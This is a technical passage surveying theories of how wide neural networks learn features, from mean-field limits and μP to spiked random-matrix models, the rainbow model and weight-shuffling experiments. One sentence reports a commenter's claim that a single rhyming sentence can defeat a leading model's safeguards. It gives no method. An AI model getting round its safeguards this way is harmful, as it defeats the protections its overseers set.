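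In spring 2018 several groups worked out what such networks do as they widen. Mei, Montanari and Nguyen (2018), in *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layer Neural Networks*, treated the units as particles in a gas. Reordering the units leaves the network's function unchanged, so its error depends only on the distribution $\rho$ of their weights. Write $\theta = (a,w)$ for the weights of one unit and $\sigma(x;\theta) = a\,\phi(w\cdot x)$ for its output. With squared error and a target $y$, each unit moves downhill on the potential

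$$\Psi(\theta;\rho) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[y\,\sigma(x;\theta)\big] + \int \mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(x;\theta)\,\sigma(x;\theta')\big]\,\rho(d\theta').$$

The first term draws a unit towards weights whose output resembles the target. The second pushes it away from outputs that the other units already supply. A unit therefore responds to the whole population through an average, which physicists call a mean field, and the population evolves as

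$$\partial_t \rho_t = \nabla_\theta\cdot\big(\rho_t\,\nabla_\theta \Psi(\theta;\rho_t)\big),$$

up to a choice of time units. This is the equation for a fluid whose particles all drift down the slope of $\Psi$, and it does not contain the number of units.

Mei and colleagues proved that training follows this equation closely if the steps are small, no training example appears twice, and the network has many more units than each unit has weights. They tested this on a network with 800 units that learned to tell apart two 40-dimensional Gaussian clouds with the same centre but different spreads. During training, histograms of the lengths of the units' weight vectors closely matched the equation's numerical solution. They acknowledge that the task is artificial, and say they chose data simple enough for explicit calculation.

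Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden (2018), in *Trainability and Accuracy of Neural Networks*, derived the size of the deviations at finite width. During training the network's output differs from the limit by order $1/\sqrt{n}$, and under certain conditions the difference eventually shrinks to order $1/n$. Their argument is a physicist's derivation without full proofs. In the limit, the function changes according to

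$$\partial_t f_t(x) = -\int M_t(x,x')\,\big(f_t(x') - f^*(x')\big)\,\nu(dx'),$$

where $f^*$ is the target and $\nu$ the distribution of inputs. Training with a fixed kernel obeys an equation of the same form, but here the kernel $M_t$ changes with time. It changes in the same way for almost every random start, so the averages stay concentrated while the kernel moves. Chizat and Bach (2018), in *On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models*, reached similar results independently.

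In the update for $a_i$ and $w_i$, only the error $e$ depends on other units. It depends on them through an average, which in a very wide network is practically the same for every random draw. The step therefore applies the same fixed transformation to each unit's own weights. If the units were independent draws from one distribution before the step, they remain independent afterward, but their shared distribution changes. Within a single unit, however, $a_i$ now depends on $w_i$, and neither needs to be Gaussian any longer.

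### Scaling deep networks

In a deep network with $n$ units per layer, each unit in a middle layer has $n$ incoming weights, so the network cannot have many more units per layer than weights per unit. Shrinking every layer's weights by the same factor also fails. If hidden weights start with a typical size of $1/n$, the terms in each sum largely cancel because their signs are random, and the preactivations are of order $1/\sqrt{n}$, which vanishes as the network widens. Yang and Hu point out that such a network gets stuck at its initial function. Hidden weights therefore have to keep their usual initial size of $1/\sqrt{n}$, and any change in scaling has to be made elsewhere.

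To find them, Yang and Hu followed powers of $n$ through a training step. Their simplest example is a linear network $f = v\cdot(Wh)$, where $h$ is the signal from the first hidden layer, $W$ is an $n \times n$ matrix and $v$ holds the output weights. Training only $W$, one step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the second layer's preactivations and the output by

$$(\Delta W)\,h = -\eta e\,\|h\|^2\,v, \qquad \Delta f = -\eta e\,\|v\|^2\,\|h\|^2 .$$

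The entries of $h$ are of order 1, so $\|h\|^2$ is of order $n$. In the standard setup the entries of $v$ have size $1/\sqrt{n}$, so $\|v\|^2$ is about 1 and the output changes by order $\eta n$. The learning rate must fall as $1/n$ to keep this change bounded as $n$ grows. Each preactivation then changes by only about $1/\sqrt{n}$, and the network is in the kernel limit.

If the entries of $v$ start at size $1/n$ instead, a learning rate of order 1 changes both the output and every preactivation by order 1. Before training, the output weights and the activations are unrelated, so the output is a sum of $n$ products with random signs, which grows as $\sqrt{n}$. One training step shifts the activations in line with the output weights, so many of the products share a sign and their sum grows as $n$. Output weights scaled to keep the random sum at order 1 would therefore make the aligned sum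 too large by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$.

The input layer has a different problem. The number of inputs stays fixed as the network widens, so its update has no sum over $n$ aligned terms to amplify it. A learning rate larger by a factor of $n$ makes up for this. Together these rules form the maximal update parameterization, μP. For plain stochastic gradient descent they amount to:

| Weights | Typical initial size | Learning rate | Effect on the next signal |
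|---|---|---|---|
| Input layer | 1 | $\eta n$ | Small gradients, offset by a large learning rate |
| Hidden layers | $1/\sqrt{n}$ | $\eta$ | Small gradients, offset by a sum over $n$ aligned terms |
| Output layer | $1/n$ | $\eta/n$ | Larger gradients and an aligned sum, offset by a small learning rate |

Yang and Hu write the rules in an equivalent form, with a single learning rate and a multiplier for each layer. They proved that, within the family of scalings they studied, μP is the only stable one in which every layer's update contributes as much as possible and the initial output weights pass on the changes in the last hidden layer. For a network with one hidden layer, μP reduces to the mean-field scaling.

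In the middle row of the table, each entry of a hidden matrix starts at order $1/\sqrt{n}$ and changes by order $1/n$. At a width of 10,000, a typical hidden weight therefore changes by about one per cent, but the preactivations change by about their own size because the small weight changes line up with the incoming signal. A histogram of individual weights could look almost the same before and after training even if the network's features had changed completely.

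Yang and Hu also proved that whenever training is stable and changes the output, a limit in this family either learns features or trains with a fixed kernel. Suppose that the activations in the last hidden layer change by order $n^{-r}$. If $r$ is negative, they blow up, and if $r = 0$, the network learns features. If $r$ is positive, the network trains with a fixed kernel, unless its output never changes. The finite-width expansions of Roberts and Yaida, which add corrections to a fixed kernel, therefore cannot be an infinite-width limit. The proof assumes tanh or a smooth version of ReLU, and a number of training steps that does not grow with width.

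Adaptive optimisers such as Adam rescale the gradients, so they need different exponents. *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023) extends the classification to these optimisers. For them, the kernel limit is replaced by a nonlinear version in which pretraining is still useless.

A feature-learning limit must also start with an output of exactly zero, and its trained function is the same for every random start. In the kernel limit, the initial output is a random function that can affect the final predictions, so these can differ between random starts.

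To test the new limit on real tasks, Yang and Hu used Word2Vec, which learns a vector for each word from text. The vectors of American cities and states were mixed together almost at random in the kernel limit, but they separated in the feature-learning networks, more clearly as width grew. On word analogies, the infinitely wide feature-learning network beat both the kernel and finite networks, and the finite networks approached its performance as they widened. The same pattern appeared when networks recognised handwritten characters from a few examples. These calculations relied on a shortcut for linear networks with one hidden layer, so they are good evidence against the kernel limit but weaker evidence about deep nonlinear networks. Engineers have since used μP to tune learning rates on small models and transfer them to large ones.

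### Dynamical mean-field theory

μP specifies how the changes scale with width but not what the network learns. Yang and Hu also derived equations for that, but the cost of solving them exactly grows exponentially with the number of training steps. Bordelon and Pehlevan (2022), in *Self-Consistent Dynamical Field Theory of Kernel Evolution in Wide Neural Networks*, obtained the same limit by a method from statistical physics called dynamical mean-field theory, which replaces the weights with a set of averages.

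Let $h_i^l(x,t)$ be the preactivation of unit $i$ in layer $l$ for input $x$ at training time $t$. Let $g_i^l(x,t)$ be the gradient of the output with respect to that preactivation, rescaled to be of order 1. The main averages are

$$\Phi^l(x,t;x',s) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \phi\big(h_i^l(x,t)\big)\,\phi\big(h_i^l(x',s)\big), \qquad G^l(x,t;x',s) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i g_i^l(x,t)\,g_i^l(x',s).$$

$\Phi$ measures how similarly a layer responds to two inputs, possibly at two different times, and $G$ does the same for the signals travelling backwards. At any time, the NTK times the learning rate is the sum over layers of $G^{l+1}\Phi^l$, so anyone who knows these averages throughout training can calculate how the output changes.

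The averages depend in turn on what the units do. The preactivation of a single unit obeys

$$h^l(x,t) = u^l(x,t) + \gamma_0\int_0^t \sum_{x'}\Big[A^{l-1}(x,t;x',s) - e(x',s)\,\Phi^{l-1}(x,t;x',s)\Big]\,g^l(x',s)\,ds .$$

The term $u^l$ comes from the initial random weights and is Gaussian with covariance $\Phi^{l-1}$. The integral adds up the effects of past training steps on the unit. A past step on the example $x'$ affects the response to $x$ in proportion to the error on $x'$, the similarity of the two inputs in the layer below, and the unit's backward signal at that step. The parameter $\gamma_0$ sets the strength of feature learning through an output multiplier of $1/(\gamma_0 n)$. When $\gamma_0 = 0$, only the Gaussian term remains and the kernel is fixed. Setting $\gamma_0 = 1$ gives the same limit as μP.

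The average $A$ corrects for the assumption, used in signal propagation, that the backward weights are independent of the forward ones. After a training step, the activations contain a term proportional to $W^\top z$, where $W$ is a hidden weight matrix and $z$ is a backward signal, and the next forward pass multiplies this term by $W$. Entry $i$ of $WW^\top z$ contains $z_i\sum_j W_{ij}^2$, which is close to $z_i$ in a wide layer. Each unit therefore receives a copy of its own backward signal, which would not happen if $W^\top$ were replaced by a matrix independent of $W$.

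A similar equation governs the backward signals, with Gaussian noise whose covariance is $G^{l+1}$. Since the averages determine the units and the units determine the averages, Bordelon and Pehlevan solve for both by repetition:

1. Guess the averages for every layer, pair of examples and pair of times.
2. Draw many random Gaussian histories with the matching covariances, and calculate from them how sample units in each layer would behave.
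3. Average over those sample units to get new values of $\Phi$, $G$ and the correction terms, and from these the errors during training.
4. Repeat until the averages stop changing.

In the second step, each sample unit has its own random histories but the same averages as every other unit in its layer. The units of a deep network also remain independent draws in the limit, because they affect one another only through these averages, which are the same for every random start. Training changes the averages, and so changes the distribution from which the units are drawn.

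Concentration is the only one of the three properties that holds fully in this limit. The kernel is no longer fixed, and independence holds between the units of a layer but not between the weights. In a finite network, the averages should fluctuate by order $1/\sqrt{n}$ around their limiting values.

Bordelon and Pehlevan checked the equations on a tanh network with three hidden layers of 2,500 units, trained on ten CIFAR-10 images. The theory reproduced the training loss, the changing distribution of preactivations and the final averages. Agreement was already close to perfect at widths of about 500. They then compared the theory with simpler methods on a linear network with five hidden layers of 1,000 units and 100 training examples. At $\gamma_0 = 1$, the full theory matched the course of training, but a fixed kernel, a first correction to that kernel and the assumption of independent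 backward weights did not.

Their calculation also shows how the effect of the depth-to-width ratio depends on the output scale. The output multiplier is $1/(\gamma\sqrt{n})$, where $n$ is the width and $\gamma = 1$ is the standard scale. When feature learning is weak, the relative change in the NTK during training is of order $\gamma^2 L/n$, where $L$ is the depth. At the standard scale, this is the ratio $L/n$ that Roberts and Yaida used. Under the mean-field scaling, $\gamma = \gamma_0\sqrt{n}$, so the change is of order $\gamma_0^2 L$ and increasing the width does not reduce it.

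### Overfitting and specialised units

These limits let the width go to infinity while the length of training stays fixed. *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks* (Montanari and Urbani, 2025) examines what happens when training continues for much longer. The network has the mean-field output scale and trains repeatedly on the same noisy examples. The inputs are Gaussian, and the target depends on a single hidden direction in them.

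At times of order 1, the network learns the hidden direction, and its errors on training data and new data fall together. For a long time afterwards, the training error falls slowly while the error on new data stays roughly constant. Overfitting starts only at times of order $n$, so a wider network overfits later. The training error then goes to zero, the error on new data rises, and the network loses the direction it had learned. Its final error on new data is that of a kernel method whose kernel does not depend on the data.

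This return to kernel behaviour happens because the output weights grow during training. By the end they are of order $\sqrt{n}$, so dividing by $n$ leaves coefficients of order $1/\sqrt{n}$, the standard scale of the kernel limit. The scale chosen at initialisation therefore does not determine whether the network shows kernel behaviour throughout training.

The mean-field description holds early in training, but a theory that sends the width to infinity first does not cover the overfitting stage. This limitation matters less for models that see each example once or a few times, as in much large-scale training. Montanari and Urbani also simplified the problem by replacing the network's error on each example, as a function of the weights, with a Gaussian random function of the same mean and covariance. They report that this simplified model describes real two-layer networks well.

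In *A Simple Mean Field Model of Feature Learning*, Göring, Nam and colleagues (2025) tested a different approximation that is also called mean-field. They trained networks using gradient descent plus random noise, which in the long run samples networks from a Bayesian distribution. Their theory replaces the interactions between units with an average influence and treats every unit as an independent draw from one distribution. The theory describes the final state at finite width and does not depend on the $1/n$ output scale.

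The task was sparse parity, in which the label is the product of a few of the inputs, each +1 or −1. The theory predicted that the network would learn nothing about the target until the training set reached a critical size, and would then abruptly align with it. Networks with 512 ReLU units roughly matched this prediction, but past the critical size they improved much faster than the theory predicted.

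Göring and colleagues traced the gap to a process they call input feature selection. Units that happen to start slightly better aligned with the relevant inputs receive larger updates, which align them further. As these few units remove most of the error, the rest receive a weaker signal and stay close to their random state. The researchers added this effect to the theory by giving each input its own adjustable variance in the distribution of weights, and the revised theory matched the learning curves across dataset sizes and noise levels.

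The distribution $\rho$ in the equations of Mei's group can take any shape, so it can represent specialised units, and this failure is not evidence against the mean-field limit itself. The failure does show that accurate predictions require the right family of distributions as well as the assumption that units are independent draws. In this case, the researchers found that family by examining trained networks.

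### The case for a learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues see these large-width limits as part of a future science they call learning mechanics. It would aim to calculate the main statistics of training, representations and performance from first principles, and leave the meaning of individual features to other methods. As support, they cite the limits themselves, solvable models, simple empirical laws, the success of μP and the similarity of representations in differently trained networks. They compare lazy training to elastic bending, which leaves a material's internal structure unchanged, and feature learning to plastic deformation, which rearranges that structure.

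Much of this programme rests on what they call the discretization hypothesis, which is that a finite network is a noisy approximation to an infinite one, as a grid of points approximates a continuous fluid. If so, finite size generally makes a network worse and is worth accepting only because it saves data, time and computation. They say that a general benefit of finite size that nothing else could provide would refute the hypothesis.

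One objection is that the equations take too much computation to solve for large datasets. With $P$ training examples and $T$ time points, the method of Bordelon and Pehlevan needs matrices with $PT$ rows and columns, and its running time grows as $(PT)^3$. Training a real network of width $n$ takes time of order $PTn^2$, so solving the equations is faster only when the width is much larger than $PT$. For all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and 100 time points, $PT$ is 5 million. A single matrix would fill about 100 terabytes, and the calculation would take roughly 25 million times as long as training a network 1,000 units wide. The full method is therefore impractical for predicting the training of a language model, but some variants need less computation, including one based on a modified form of gradient descent that other researchers have applied to the whole of CIFAR-10.

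Simon and colleagues reply that a theory can be useful without reproducing an entire model. μP is evidence for this, because its rules come from counting powers of $n$, without solving the equations. But they admit that the theory does not fully explain μP's success, since engineers train models at widths far smaller than their datasets, whereas the proofs hold the amount of data fixed as the width grows. They suggest that theorists may need limits in which data and width grow together. An infinitely wide network can fit any fixed dataset perfectly, so the fixed-data limit cannot reproduce the observed relation between a language model's size and its error.

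The data are a harder problem than the amount of computation. The successful calculations in this section used Gaussian clouds, a single hidden direction, parity or a handful of images. Simon and colleagues accept that a complete theory must include the structure of natural data, and they list describing that structure as an open problem. The mean-field equations apply to any dataset in principle, but they take the data as an input. Researchers can use them to predict how a wide network would respond to the statistics of language only after someone has worked out which of those statistics matter.

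## The view that trained weights are random apart from learned directions

The mean-field equations let the distribution of units change in any way, which is part of why they are hard to solve. A simpler possibility is that training changes the weights along a few directions and leaves the rest as random as before. A trained layer would then be a random matrix plus a few learned directions, and random matrix theory would still describe most of it.

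### What one gradient step adds

The idea is clearest after a single step. Take the two-layer network with the mean-field output scale again, with $d$ inputs, standard Gaussian output weights $a_i$, and first-layer weights of variance $1/d$, so that each $w_i$ has a length of about 1. Hold the output weights fixed and train the first layer for one step on $P$ examples $x_p$ with labels $y_p$. The initial output is close to zero, so the error on each example is simply its label with the sign reversed. Unit $i$ therefore moves by

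$$\Delta w_i = \frac{\eta}{\sqrt{n}}\,a_i\,\frac{1}{P}\sum_{p} y_p\,\phi'(w_i\cdot x_p)\,x_p ,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate in the units of Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2022), in *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning*. Inside the sum, only the slope $\phi'$ differs from unit to unit. Replacing it with its average $\mu$ over a standard Gaussian gives

$$\Delta w_i \approx \frac{\eta\mu}{\sqrt{n}}\,a_i\,\hat\beta, \qquad \hat\beta = \frac{1}{P}\sum_p y_p\,x_p .$$

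Every unit moves along the same direction $\hat\beta$, by an amount proportional to its own output weight, so the changes to all the units form a matrix of rank one. Ba and colleagues proved that the largest singular value of the neglected part of the gradient is smaller than that of the rank-one part by a factor of about $1/\sqrt{P}$. Their proof assumes Gaussian inputs, and that the width, the number of inputs and the number of examples all grow in proportion.

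The direction $\hat\beta$ is a crude linear estimate of the target. It consists of the target's linear component, if there is one, plus sampling noise that shrinks as the number of examples per input grows. The rank-one matrix's only nonzero singular value is $s = \eta\mu\|\hat\beta\|$. If $\eta$ is of order 1, $s$ is comparable to the singular values of the random weights, but each unit's weight vector changes by only about $s/\sqrt{n}$, which is 3 per cent of its length when $s = 3$ and the width is 10,000. If $\eta$ is of order $\sqrt{n}$, each weight vector changes by about its own length, as it does under μP.

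Ba and colleagues then fitted new output weights to fresh examples by ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights. After a small step ($\eta$ of order 1), the network did better than one with untrained features and the same penalty, but it could not beat the best linear model. The number of examples was proportional to the number of inputs, $d$, which is too few to fit even a general quadratic function, since that has about $d^2/2$ coefficients. As both numbers grow in proportion, the nonlinear features act like linear ones with added noise, a property called Gaussian equivalence.

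The equivalence holds after any fixed number of small training steps. These steps make the weights depend on the data and on each other, but the units' weight vectors stay nearly perpendicular, which is enough for the proof. In simulations, the predictions stayed accurate for 50 steps, though the equivalence can fail in longer training.

After a large step ($\eta$ of order $\sqrt{n}$), the equivalence no longer holds, and the network can beat every linear model. When the activation function and the target both used the error function, an S-shaped curve, the error on new data fell in proportion to $d/P$. Ba and colleagues could prove this advantage only for certain pairs of activation and target, and they expect most targets to need more than one step.

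### Between small and large steps

Moniri, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *A Theory of Non-Linear Feature Learning with One Gradient Step*, filled in the range between these two cases. Suppose $\eta$ grows as $n^{\alpha}$. After the step, the preactivation of unit $i$ contains an extra term proportional to $n^{\alpha-1/2}a_i\,(\hat\beta\cdot x)$. Expanding the activation function in powers of that term produces one rank-one matrix for each power $k$, with a row for each example and a column for each unit. The singular value of this matrix is of order $n^{1+k(\alpha-1/2)}$, against $\sqrt{n}$ for the random features, so the $k$-th power stands clear of them when

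$$\alpha > \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{2k}.$$

The linear feature appears for any $\alpha$ above 0, the quadratic one above 1/4, the cubic one above 1/3, and so on. The weights contain only one learned direction in every case, but a larger step lets the network compute more complicated functions of the input's projection on that direction.

All the powers matter at $\alpha = 1/2$. *Asymptotics of feature learning in two-layer networks after one gradient-step* (Cui, Pesce and colleagues, 2024) models the weights in this case as a random matrix plus one spike. A network with these weights can learn nonlinear functions along the spike but only linear functions in the remaining directions. The paper derives its error formula using the replica method of statistical physics, which is not rigorous, but the formula closely matched simulations.

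One of their examples has 2,000 inputs, 2,000 units, a tanh target and 5,000 training samples for the gradient step. Their formulas give a spike of about 49, while the largest singular value of the random part is near 2. The cosine of the angle between the learned direction and the true one is 0.84. The variance of the random part also rises by about 10 per cent, because at this step size the neglected part of the gradient is large enough to act like extra noise. A bulk that still looks random after training may therefore have a different variance than it had at the start.

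### Further steps and deeper layers

One gradient step adds one learned direction to the weights, and only if the target has a linear component. Moniri and Hassani (2026), in *Feature Learning in Linear-Width Two-Layer Networks*, calculated how many new directions a second step adds. If the two step sizes grow as $n^{\alpha_1}$ and $n^{\alpha_2}$, with both exponents below 1/2, the number is $\alpha_2/(1/2-\alpha_1)$ rounded down, up to a limit set by the activation function. When $\alpha_1+\alpha_2$ is below 1/2, the second step adds no new directions, and two steps on the same data amount to one step of the combined size.

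The result of the second step also depends on whether it uses the same examples as the first. Moniri and Hassani simulated a network of 20,000 tanh units with the target $z^3-3z$, where $z$ is the input's projection on a hidden direction. This target has no linear component, so the first step produced a spike that did not align with the hidden direction. A second step on the same examples produced another spike, which did align with it. When the second step used fresh examples, nothing in the weights aligned with the hidden direction.

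The difference arises because $\hat\beta$ is a sum over the training examples, so $\hat\beta\cdot x_p$ contains a multiple of $y_p$, the label of example $p$. When the second step reuses that example, the gradient involves higher powers of the label. The cube of this target has a linear component, even though the target has none.

Bhandarkar and Hanin (2026), in *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks*, extended the one-step analysis to many layers by leaving out the nonlinear function. Let $K$ be the matrix of similarities between the training inputs and $y$ the vector of labels. In the infinite-width limit, one step changes the kernel of layer $\ell$ from $K$ to

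$$K + \frac{\eta^2}{P^2}\,\big(1^2+2^2+\dots+\ell^2\big)\,K y\,y^\top K .$$

Each layer acquires one spike related to the labels, and the spike is 385 times stronger in layer 10 than in layer 1. A spike is evidence that the network has responded to the labels, but it does not always improve predictions. Ridge regression with the new kernel gives the old predictions multiplied by a constant of at least 1, which offsets some of the shrinkage caused by the penalty. If the inputs vary equally in all directions, no step size or penalty beats well-tuned ridge regression on the original inputs. The training step can help when the data vary strongly along one direction and the target depends on that direction.

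Full training can find directions that the first steps miss. *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) analyses gradient descent in two-layer networks with a small, fixed number of hidden units. Training first learns the directions with the largest gradients. As these gradients shrink, it starts to follow directions in which the loss curves downwards. Learning in this later stage requires the number of examples per input dimension to exceed a threshold. The paper derives this threshold and uses it to explain grokking, in which a network suddenly improves on new data long after it has fitted its training data.

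Except in the deep linear case, all these results assume targets that depend on a few hidden directions, so a network trained on such a target can be expected to learn a few directions. Experiments must determine whether training on natural images or text has the same effect.

### When a learned direction becomes visible

Such an experiment needs a way to find learned directions in a trained matrix. Looking at the matrix's spectrum, the obvious method, can miss some of them.

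Take an $n\times n$ matrix $W$ of independent entries with variance $1/n$. Its singular values run from 0 to 2. Add a learned direction of strength $s$, which means a matrix $s\,uv^\top$ with $u$ and $v$ of length 1. Multiplying $v$ by the sum gives $Wv + su$. The random part $Wv$ has a length of about 1 and is almost perpendicular to $u$, so the result has length $\sqrt{1+s^2}$. A slightly tilted input is stretched a little more, and the largest possible stretch is the top singular value,

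$$s + \frac{1}{s} \quad\text{if } s > 1, \qquad\text{and}\qquad 2 \quad\text{if } s \le 1 .$$

A direction of strength $s=3$ produces a singular value of 3.33, well above the random values. Noise raises the singular value above 3 and also tilts the top singular vector away from the true direction, so the squared cosine between the two is $1-1/s^2$, or 0.89. If the strength is only 0.9, the largest singular value stays at 2, and in the large-$n$ limit its singular vector is unrelated to the learned direction. Mathematicians call the threshold between these cases, at strength 1, the BBP transition, after Jinho Baik, Gérard Ben Arous and Sandrine Péché. Ba and colleagues proved the corresponding result for one gradient step, including for matrices that are not square.

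A hidden direction can still affect what the network computes. Someone who knows $u$ and $v$ can calculate $u^\top W' v$ for the trained matrix $W'$. The learned part contributes 0.9, while at a width of 10,000 the random part typically contributes about 0.01, so the direction is easy to detect. Someone with a copy of the initial weights can subtract them from $W'$ to isolate the change made by training. An apparently random bulk in any network therefore limits how strong each hidden direction can be, but does not show that training left that part of the matrix unchanged.

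### Random units with a learned covariance

One gradient step makes the weights depend on the data without destroying their randomness. Treat $\hat\beta$ as fixed. The new weights of unit $i$ are then the sum of two independent Gaussian terms, $w_i$ and a multiple of $a_i\hat\beta$. As in the mean-field limit, the units remain independent draws. Their shared distribution is still Gaussian, and only its covariance has changed, from $\tfrac{1}{d}I$ to

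$$C = \frac{1}{d}\,I + \frac{\eta^2\mu^2}{n}\,\hat\beta\hat\beta^\top .$$

The rainbow model of Guth and colleagues proposes that the weights in every layer of a fully trained network are random apart from a learned covariance, which can favour many directions to different degrees. The name comes from signal processing, where noise is called white if it has equal variance in all directions and coloured otherwise.

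Depth adds a complication. Since a different random start rotates a layer's activations, the weights of the next layer must rotate in the same way or they will respond to the wrong directions. Let $C_j$ be the covariance of layer $j$ in a fixed set of reference coordinates, and let $A_{j-1}$ be the matrix that rotates one network's activations in layer $j-1$ into those coordinates. In the Gaussian version of the model, the weights are

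$$W_j = G_j\,\hat C_j^{1/2}, \qquad \hat C_j = A_{j-1}^\top\, C_j\, A_{j-1},$$

where the entries of $G_j$ are independent standard Gaussian numbers. The factor $\hat C_j^{1/2}$ strengthens the learned directions, and $G_j$ distributes them among the units at random. At initialisation $C_j$ is the identity matrix, the rotations cancel and the layers are independent. After training, the rotations carry all the dependence between layers, and the units of a layer are independent only once the layers below are given. Guth and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, networks built this way all compute the same function as their widths go to infinity. Concentration therefore survives in the model, even though training has changed the kernels.

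### Replacing the trained weights with new random ones

If the model is right, the particular weights of a trained network should not matter, and any other draw with the same covariances should work about as well. Guth and colleagues tested this on scattering networks trained on CIFAR-10. These are convolutional networks whose spatial filters are fixed wavelets, so training adjusts only the weights that mix channels. The network had seven hidden layers, with 64, 128 and 256 channels in the first three and 512 in the rest, and they trained versions with all the widths scaled up or down together. They then built a new network from each trained one:

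1. Estimate the weight covariance of every layer of the trained network.
2. Draw a new first layer at random from its covariance.
3. Run the training images through the new layer, and find the rotation that best matches its activations to those of the trained network.
4. Rotate the next layer's covariance accordingly, draw that layer, and continue upwards.
5. Rotate the trained network's final classifier to fit the new activations, or train a new classifier.

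At the largest width, the trained network classified 92 per cent of the test images correctly. The resampled network reached 85 per cent with the rotated classifier and 89 per cent with a retrained one. Resampling reduced accuracy more in narrower networks.

The resampled networks keep most of the accuracy, though with the rotated classifier the error rate nearly doubles, from 8 to 15 per cent. Guth and colleagues point out that most methods based on fixed convolutional kernels, which learn no features, stay below 83 per cent on CIFAR-10, but they also cite a kernel from an untrained, infinitely wide convolutional network that reached 90 per cent. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 alone is therefore weak evidence that the covariances contain everything important a network has learned. The better evidence is that the resampled networks approach the trained originals as the width grows.

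A covariance is also large. For a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, it has about 131,000 independent entries, half as many as the weight matrix. It is a short description only if few directions matter. In a smaller network with three hidden layers, projecting the second layer's weights onto about 30 of 128 directions did not reduce accuracy. Much of this subspace could be found without labels. In the early layers of the seven-layer network, the directions in which the incoming activations varied most were almost as good a choice as the main directions of the learned covariance. Labels mattered more in the deeper layers.

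### How the random part survives training

The researchers also tracked each unit's weights during training by recording their components along the main directions of the layer's final covariance. Along each direction, training mostly multiplied every unit's component by the same factor. If three units started with components of 0.5, −1 and 2 along a direction that training amplified fourfold, they would finish near 2, −4 and 8. Components along the strongest directions grew first, and those along the weak ones hardly changed.

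For each direction, Guth and colleagues compared the list of components at the end of training with the list at the start. Their cosine similarity remained of order 1, whereas two unrelated lists of 512 numbers would typically have a similarity of about 0.04. Training had changed $\hat C_j$ and left $G_j$ approximately at its initial value. Dividing out the learned covariance, which is called whitening, nearly recovered the network's initial random weights.

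In the one-step theory, however, a unit's new component along $\hat\beta$ depends on its output weight, which is unrelated to its previous component. A spike of strength 3 would reduce the cosine similarity to about 0.32. In a square matrix, amplifying a direction by a factor $a$ gives the same singular values as adding a direction of strength $\sqrt{a^2-1}$, so the spectrum cannot be used to tell the two processes apart. Amplification is therefore visible only when $a$ exceeds $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, and a direction that training has strengthened by a third stays hidden in the bulk.

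Whitening also tests how random the remaining part is. After whitening, 2, 4 and 8 per cent of the weights' eigenvalues fell outside the Marchenko-Pastur range in layers 2, 4 and 6 of the seven-layer network, respectively. Before whitening, the share in layer 6 was over 25 per cent, so most of the departure from a random spectrum came from the covariance. But the fit was worse in deeper layers, and Guth and colleagues state that trained weights can be statistically distinguished from Gaussian ones.

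### Harder tasks and ordinary networks

The Gaussian version has so far worked only in favourable conditions. On ImageNet, a much larger and more varied collection of photographs, Guth and colleagues found it inadequate for scattering networks of the widths used in practice. They suggest that a network has to be wide relative to the difficulty of its task for the Gaussian version to hold. The fixed wavelets also help, because a standard convolutional network learns its own spatial filters, which respond to edges of particular orientations and sizes, and no single Gaussian distribution produces such a set of filters.

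Other parts of the model held up better on ImageNet. In most layers of a ResNet-18, a standard residual network, the activations from different random starts became more alike, after rotation, as the width increased. In the last few layers, however, the remaining difference was still about as large as the activations themselves at the greatest width tried. The trend suggests that wider networks would agree more closely, but none were tested. The network's weight spectra had almost none of the Marchenko-Pastur tail that the scattering networks retained, so they showed little sign of a random bulk left unchanged by training.

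The evidence for the model's account of dependence between layers is also narrow. The researchers checked that covariances from different random starts agree after rotation, but only in scattering networks with three hidden layers, because larger ones required too much computation. They did not test whether rotations also account for the finer details of the weight distribution.

The model also does not predict the covariances, which have to be measured in a trained network. Simon and colleagues, including Guth, accept assumptions about trained weights as temporary tools but want a theory that eventually derives them from the training process. The one-step results do derive a covariance from the data, but only for the start of training and for simple targets.

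The Gaussian model also cannot account for specialised units. If a layer's units are all drawn from the same Gaussian distribution, what the layer has learned lies in the directions they share, and each unit is an arbitrary mixture of those directions. Yet researchers have repeatedly found individual units in ImageNet networks that respond to recognisable things. Guth and colleagues cite these findings as a sign that a single Gaussian is too simple, and suggest using a mixture of several so that different groups of units could specialise.

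## The view that training creates structure no random model captures

The fourth view is that a trained network depends on particular weights in particular places, which a description built from averages leaves out. On this view, replacing a layer's units with fresh independent draws from one distribution would change what the layer does. The omission could matter most for rare behaviour. The essay *Interpretability through two lenses* recommends looking for simple laws of language models, like those of thermodynamics. One commenter objected that a single rhyming sentence can defeat a leading model's safeguards, and that a theory which averages over millions of parameters would miss such an event.

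### Shuffling the weights

In *The Early Phase of Neural Network Training*, Frankle, Schwab and Morcos (2020) tested whether the positions of a network's weights matter by rearranging them early in training. They used ResNet-20, a residual network with 272,000 weights, trained on CIFAR-10. Ordinary training takes about 64,000 steps and ends at 91.5 per cent accuracy. The network reaches 55 per cent after 400 steps and nearly 80 per cent after 2,000.

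The researchers used pruned networks, which can be as accurate as full ones but show the effects of a bad starting point more clearly. To make one, they trained the network to the end, deleted the 20 per cent of weights with the smallest magnitudes, and reset the others to their values at an early step $k$. They repeated this cycle, and eight rounds left 16.8 per cent of the weights. When retrained, the pruned network is as accurate as the full one if $k$ is at least 500, but less accurate if its weights are reset to their original random values. The first 500 steps must therefore add something that the pruned network needs.

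To find out what early training changes, Frankle and colleagues took the weights at step 500 or 2,000, shuffled them, and trained the pruned network from there. At both steps, shuffling the weights across the whole network or within each layer cancelled the entire benefit of early training, and accuracy dropped to the level of a pruned network restarted from its original random weights. Shuffling only within each convolutional filter did slightly less damage. The paper plots the accuracies of the shuffled networks without listing them. Shuffling would have done no harm if early training had changed only the distribution of the weights, for example by making some of them larger.

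Swapping weights only with others of the same sign preserved part of the benefit. Within layers, this restriction helped slightly at step 500 and substantially at step 2,000. But networks with the signs from step 500 and the initial magnitudes did no better than the original initialisation, while networks with the magnitudes from step 500 and the initial signs kept some of the gain.

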